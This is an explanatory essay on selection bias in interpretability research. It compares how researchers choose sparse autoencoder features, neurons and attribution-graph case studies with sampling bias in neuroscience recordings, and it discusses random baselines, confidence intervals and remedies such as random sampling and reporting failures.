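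Other dense features seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. Many come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one article, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for its buyer, but in another text it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues artificially activated such features and used a language model to match the resulting text to examples of what activates them. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the model rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from elsewhere. Any fixed label for these features would be wrong most of the time, even if it fitted the examples it was based on.

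### Features without a good explanation

Researchers can also leave out live features because they don't understand them. Bricken and colleagues guarded against this by having one of them rate a random sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activation, not just the misleading top end. On a scale where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

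This is good evidence that a typical feature in that dictionary was easier to interpret than a typical neuron. The medians don't show how many features made no sense. The sample also came from only the 3,636 features left after the exclusions, but those exclusions could make only a modest difference. If 70 percent of the remaining features were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the share for the whole dictionary would still be 62 percent.

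Bricken and colleagues call the features they describe at length cherry-picked, and their Arabic feature shows how clear such a feature can be. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the text but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises to 98 percent for strong activations and falls to 25 percent for the weakest. The feature still didn't respond to several instances of the prefix "al-", which activated a different Arabic feature.

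Templeton and colleagues likewise chose main examples that were straightforward to interpret. They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to explain. However, they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present, partly because it is hard to generate unbiased examples of a concept.

As with GPT-2's neurons, an explanation of a feature can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but whose explanation covers every "stop". They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

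### Interpretable features from random networks

A good explanation doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used a language model to explain them. To score each explanation, they gave it to a language model and tested whether the model could tell if marks in a text correctly showed where the feature was active.

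In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred. A network with random weights still passes on information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find an easily explained feature in it, such as one for the word "nature", even though the network has learned nothing.

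In the later layers of trained models, features depended less on single tokens, while features from random networks remained tied to one or a few. The scores don't capture this difference, and a report that keeps only the best-explained features could favour the simple ones.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-word features in the shuffled model but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, because they also found lower scores for random networks when the models were small.

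Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version, and the weights that decide when a feature is active in another. In a third, they let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. These partly random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When features were used to edit specific facts, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

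Directions in the version with limited movement could still learn a good deal. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with something learned, whereas two random directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The comparison shows that dictionaries whose training differed greatly can score nearly the same on standard tests, so a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Because the restricted directions could still learn, it doesn't show that fully trained autoencoders learn nothing useful.

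### How often attribution graphs succeed

Researchers also use learned features to trace how a model reaches an answer, by drawing attribution graphs that show which features influence which others between the prompt and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using 30 million features from a method related to sparse autoencoders. The features fail to reproduce some of the model's activity, and the graphs represent this remainder as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

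In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that an intermediate step of this kind affects the answer.

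Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools, and say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because they chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, their informal estimate doesn't mean that researchers can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour.

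When a graph shows nothing, the reason is often unclear. In about half the rhyming poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a line's final word that were active before the model began writing the line, which suggests planning. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned using concepts for which the dictionary had no feature. A neuroscientist who records no spikes from part of the cortex faces a similar ambiguity.

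The successful cases have since become evidence in other debates. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku working through a medical case to argue that the model can follow a route resembling understanding, while noting that the graph only approximates the model. One well-tested case is enough to support the claim that this sometimes happens. To learn how often, researchers would need to sample prompts at random and count those for which the graph reveals nothing.

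## Which lessons carry over to interpretability

Reports on brains and on artificial networks go wrong in the same way when three things are true:

1. Researchers are more likely to examine units that have a certain property.
2. Across all units, that property goes along with the quantity they want to estimate.
3. They describe the units they examined as if they were typical.

The resulting estimate is biased. If q is a unit's chance of being examined and y is the quantity of interest, then in a large sample

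average y of examined units − average y of all units = Cov(q, y) / average q,

where Cov(q, y), the covariance, is the average of q × y minus the product of the two averages. It is zero if q and y are unrelated. In an earlier example, 40 percent of neurons responded, and they had a 60 percent chance of being in the data, compared with 20 percent for the rest. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.096. Dividing by 0.36 gives 0.27, the difference between the true share of 40 percent and the measured 67 percent. The number of units examined doesn't appear in the formula, so examining more of them in the same way doesn't help.

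### Selection, correlation and description

Electrodes can detect only neurons that fire. Interpretability researchers can read every unit in a network, so which ones they study is up to them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, ranks features by how strongly they respond to their top 50 image patches and keeps the top 100. It then picks eight that are easy to interpret, such as features for landing gear and biplane struts, and measures how removing each one affects predictions on its top 50 patches. This is a sensible way to test whether several kinds of feature can affect predictions, but it can't show how many features do.

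Selection biases an electrode study's estimate when the property that makes neurons more likely to be recorded correlates with the quantity being estimated. Electrodes favor active neurons, which are more likely to be responsive, so electrode studies overestimate the share of responsive neurons. But electrodes and calcium imaging largely agreed about which stimuli neurons prefer. In interpretability, this correlation is often much stronger. If researchers choose units because they are clear, and readers want to know how clear a network's units are, researchers are selecting for nearly the same thing readers want to estimate.

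The comparison is weakest in how researchers describe their samples, because Anthropic's researchers have called their own examples cherry-picked or biased. A careful reader won't mistake those examples for typical cases, but summaries are often less careful. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines the claim that "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features", which appears in almost the same words in Anthropic's papers of 2023 and 2024. The claim is true if some features are interpretable, but a reader could easily take it to mean that most are. The paper also asks how researchers can tell which features track human concepts, given that some don't.

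### What full access changes

The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can access every neuron, record it without noise, and return to it later. Some networks also reuse the same weights across an image, which leaves few distinct neurons to study. By the essay's count, the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for someone to look at them all, while the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons.

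Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, which removes the electrode's sampling problem, but someone still has to interpret each unit. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features. Interpreting them at five minutes each would take one person a million hours, or 500 working years. Language models are faster but cost money, and researchers who can't afford to evaluate every unit have to choose which ones to evaluate.

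Experiments on artificial networks are also easier to repeat. According to the essay, researchers at different institutions can all study the same car detector in InceptionV1, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting neuron. If the network is public, a sceptic can also draw a new random sample of its units, which outsiders can't do with a proprietary model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Repeating an experiment on a hand-picked unit only confirms the result for that unit, and even a fair sample from one network may not describe another. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites evidence that high-level mechanisms stay consistent while the neurons that carry them out vary considerably.

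Unlike the number of neurons, the number of learned features depends on the dictionary, so the share of clear features can change even when the network doesn't. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 features are clear, and a new dictionary splits each clear one into three equally clear ones. The share rises to 14 percent (1,500 of 11,000).

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare interpretability with neuroscience and stress that findings in both depend on the method of measurement. They note that individual features can differ between autoencoders, while the subspaces (sets of directions) that groups of features cover together remain reproducible. A percentage of features therefore depends on the autoencoder's dictionary as well as the network. Electrode studies have no close equivalent to this problem, although poor spike sorting can also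 change the number of units.

### What one good example can support

One well-tested case is enough to show that something exists. Lindsey and colleagues call the case studies in their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but say they can't guarantee it. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, and tried to run these validation experiments only after choosing the cases. Choosing a case for its clear graph doesn't guarantee that the later experiment will work, so the experiment is still a fair test of that case.

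To estimate how common something is, researchers need to know how many cases they examined as well as how many showed it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same form of prompt as the Dallas example and reports interventions on 2,450 pairs of examples. Intervening on the state and capital features together scored a hit in 43.6 percent of pairs, compared with 24.1 percent for the state alone and 8.3 percent for the city alone. These rates apply only to that paper's model and methods, but they show why one successful case can't establish how often an intervention works. The paper also warns that its case studies "select for extremes" and bases its general claims on the full tables.

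To explain how a network does something, researchers also need to know how much of the behaviour their units account for. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, in which analysts could still decode information about the task after excluding individually selective neurons. A complete list of selective units could therefore leave out much of the explanation.

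A gallery of good examples shows little about how common they are. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 units, 500 (5 percent) are clean, meaning that a short description fits nearly everything that activates them. A researcher ranks the units by clarity and publishes the top twenty. All twenty are clean, but they would also be clean if the network had only 20 clean units or if all 10,000 were clean. Readers can conclude only that at least 0.2 percent of the units are clean.

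A second researcher examines 100 units at random and will typically find about five clean ones. If p is the share found in a sample of n units, a standard 95 percent interval for the true share is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Finding five in 100 gives an interval of roughly 2 to 11 percent. Finding 50 in 1,000 would narrow it to between 4 and 6.5 percent. The intervals would be about the same if the network had 10 million units, so a useful estimate doesn't require an enormous sample.

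However, random sampling is a poor way to find good examples, because twenty random units would contain only one clean unit on average. A researcher who wants a clean unit for an experiment should pick from a ranked list of units, and use a separate random sample to estimate how common clean units are.

### A real panel of features

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) provides a real case where both kinds of sample are available. Boltz-1 is an open-source model that predicts the structures of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. To test a feature, Jedryszek and Crook showed a language model four stretches of protein where the feature was active and one where it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. A feature passed if the language model was right at least half the time, when guessing would be right 20 percent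 of the time.

Evaluating every feature this way takes a lot of work, so they looked for an easier way to choose promising ones. One option was to use stability, meaning how closely a feature matches features from autoencoders trained from other random starting values. Of the 141 features in the panel, 17 were stable, and nine of those (53 percent) passed. In the whole panel, 17 features (12 percent) passed. Someone who tested only the stable features and described them as typical would have overstated the pass rate more than fourfold.

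The 12 percent estimate has a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 18 percent and applies only to features in a particular range of activation frequency. Jedryszek and Crook disclose that they chose this range after an earlier sampling design found nothing.

Filtering for stability also changed the mix of features. Of the 17 passing features, five marked sites that matter to a protein's function, such as places where it binds zinc, but only one of those five was stable. Most features that responded to an amino acid in nearly every context survived the filter, while most that responded to it only in special contexts did not. This resembles the shortage of slow pyramidal tract neurons in electrode recordings, where cells that were easier to record were taken to represent the whole tract.

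In language models, selecting for stability may have the opposite effect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that explanations of stable features more often described how words function in context, while those of unstable features more often described letters, prefixes or punctuation. Stable features were also about 4.5 times as likely to have an explanation with a perfect score. Selecting for stability therefore favours easily explained features in both cases, but it may favour simple features in one model and more abstract ones in another.

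Even the unfiltered pass rate depends on what the test measures. Jedryszek and Crook found that a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted picked the odd one out slightly more often than the language model (36.3 percent compared with 34.3). The rule also passed 16 of the 17 features that the language model passed. A feature could therefore pass mainly because it marked the same amino acid each time, whether or not the language model detected anything about the protein's function.

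### The case against cherry-picking, and the reply

In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They accept that a single success can illustrate a method or provide a specific insight, but they object to judging a method by its best cases. They think this leads readers to overestimate the method and moves the field towards methods that can explain only simple processes. They want researchers to test methods on tasks chosen at random or for their difficulty, and to say plainly when a method succeeds only in limited cases.

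Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, compare cherry-picking results to publication bias, in which journals print successful experiments and the failures go unseen. They add that researchers often evaluate methods on toy models, and they call the combination "streetlight interpretability" because it means searching only where the light is good. Another review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), repeats the criticism and says that cherry-picked results aren't enough to show that anyone understands a neuron.

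One reply is that a field has to start with cases it can solve. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* suggests that curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges in images, may be among the easiest parts of a network to explain, and that a random neuron could be much harder. But it doesn't recommend jumping straight to random neurons, because researchers would learn how hard they are by working through more examples. This is a good argument about the order of work, but it gives no reason to expect the harder cases to resemble the easy ones.

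Some interpretability work aims only to find a few important features. Räuker and colleagues list fixing bugs and showing why a model fails among the uses of interpretability. An engineer who finds a feature that causes a harmful error, and shows that removing it fixes the error, has a useful result even if every other feature remains unexplained. The engineer does have to show that the feature matters, because a feature can be easy to interpret without mattering.

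The reply doesn't apply to claims that a network lacks a particular kind of feature. If no unit in a random sample of 100 has such a feature, an auditor can be 95 percent confident only that less than about 3 percent of all units have one. In a network with 10,000 units, almost 300 could still have one.

Lindsey and colleagues defend qualitative case studies by arguing that a microscope's usefulness ultimately depends on the discoveries it makes possible. That is a fair standard for a tool of discovery, since one remarkable finding may justify building it. But someone who wants to rely on the tool for the next prompt also needs to know how often it works. Lindsey and colleagues' rough estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts helps with this.

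### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

A reader who sees only the published examples usually can't tell how the researchers chose them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this problem for explanations that tell someone which changes would have reversed a decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that a higher income and two more years of work would have secured the loan. If changing the applicant's recorded gender would also have secured it, the bank has a motive to leave that out.

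In one test, a program generated ten explanations for each person in a data set. The provider claimed to report the explanation that changed the fewest facts, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code and the stated rule checked the first ten people and found nothing wrong. Among the first 100 people, eight had received an explanation that changed more facts than another available one.

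This is roughly what one would expect, because if 8 percent of cases reveal the deception, ten random cases will reveal nothing 43 percent of the time (0.92¹⁰). An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Many cases reveal nothing because several explanations tie for the fewest changes, so the provider can pick a convenient one without breaking the stated rule.

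Average quality doesn't reveal the selection either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any fact and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer facts on average, so it looked better by the provider's own standard. This can happen because the program stops at the first explanation that works, so chance in the search can outweigh the effect of the restriction.

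They conclude that rerunning a stated procedure can show that it could have produced a reported explanation, but not that the provider withheld nothing. Similarly, a reader can confirm that a published feature activates on the examples shown without learning how many other features the researchers looked at first. Most researchers who show their clearest features aren't trying to deceive anyone, but readers still lack that information. If the network and the dictionary are public, a reader can draw a new random sample of features. This won't reveal what the researchers left out, but it will show how common clear features are.

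Hinns and colleagues therefore favour rules that providers fix in advance, such as a declared set of random seeds, over attempts to detect selection afterwards. Interpretability researchers could similarly choose which units to examine before looking at any of them.

### Which remedy removes which error

| Remedy | Error it removes | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the denominator | Mistaking a number of successes for a success rate | The cases tried may themselves be a biased selection |
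| Random sample of units | Choosing units for their clarity | Rare kinds of unit may not appear |
| Sample stratified by activity | Missing units that are rarely active | Shares are wrong without reweighting |
| Null baseline | Counting chance matches and by-products of the method as findings | The baseline may rule out the wrong alternative |
| Reporting failures | Losing unsuccessful attempts from the record | Readers can't check that the list is complete |
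| Weighting by causal effect | Treating clear units as important ones | Units that back each other up can seem unimportant |

A stratified sample takes a set number of units from each level of activity, so it includes rarely active ones. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 units in the invented network are rarely active and 2 percent of them are clean, while the other 1,000 are often active and 32 percent of them are clean, which again makes 500 clean units in total. A researcher who examines 50 units of each kind will find about 1 and 16 clean ones, or 17 percent of the sample. To estimate the share for the whole network, the researcher has to weight each group by its size, which gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 percent. Showing examples from a unit's whole range of activation, as Bricken and colleagues did, applies the same principle to inputs.

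Null baselines address a different error, because even a random sample can contain units that only seem meaningful. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that learned features can match a concept by chance, as the neurons in Knauer and Rodner's study could.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper produces a similar result with a language model that has random weights. Some of the model's activity correlates with whether film reviews are positive, although the model has learned nothing.

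Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations, but not a pattern that is much stronger than chance and also appears in random networks. To catch this, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty versions are enough for a basic test, because if the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers have to pick the baseline that matches their claim. Random weights test whether training matters, while shuffled labels test whether the finding depends on the labelled concept. The baselines from Korznikov and colleagues came close to trained autoencoders on interpretability, which shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a high score.

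The salmon paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements, since that work is meant to generate hypotheses. This seems right as long as the researchers present the results as hypotheses. They can still keep a count of what they try, which takes little effort at the time, while nobody can reconstruct the count later. Jedryszek and Crook set a good example by disclosing their earlier null result. Otherwise, readers would have no reason to suspect that the frequency range was not the one originally planned.

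Researchers who weight units by causal effect report how much of the network's performance depends on the clear units, rather than what share of units are clear. Suppose 500 of 10,000 units are clear. If they account for 60 percent of the effect on some task, they matter far more than their 5 percent share suggests, and if they account for 1 percent, they matter far less. Weighting also reduces the problem of split features, because three features that together replace one should have about the same combined effect.

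*Position* cites Leavitt and Morcos's experiments as a warning and concludes that selectivity was a side effect of training. That conclusion is too strong for individual neurons such as the bed neuron, which its network relied on to recognise certain rooms. We can distinguish such a neuron from one that is merely easy to interpret by measuring each neuron's effect on the network's output.

Effects can be hard to measure, however, because other units may compensate for a missing one. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly compensated for removed ones, by an amount that varied across inputs. An intervention can also exaggerate a unit's importance. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that depend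 on the region. Researchers who weight units by causal effect should therefore remove them both singly and in groups, and test them on ordinary inputs as well as on the ones that activate them most.
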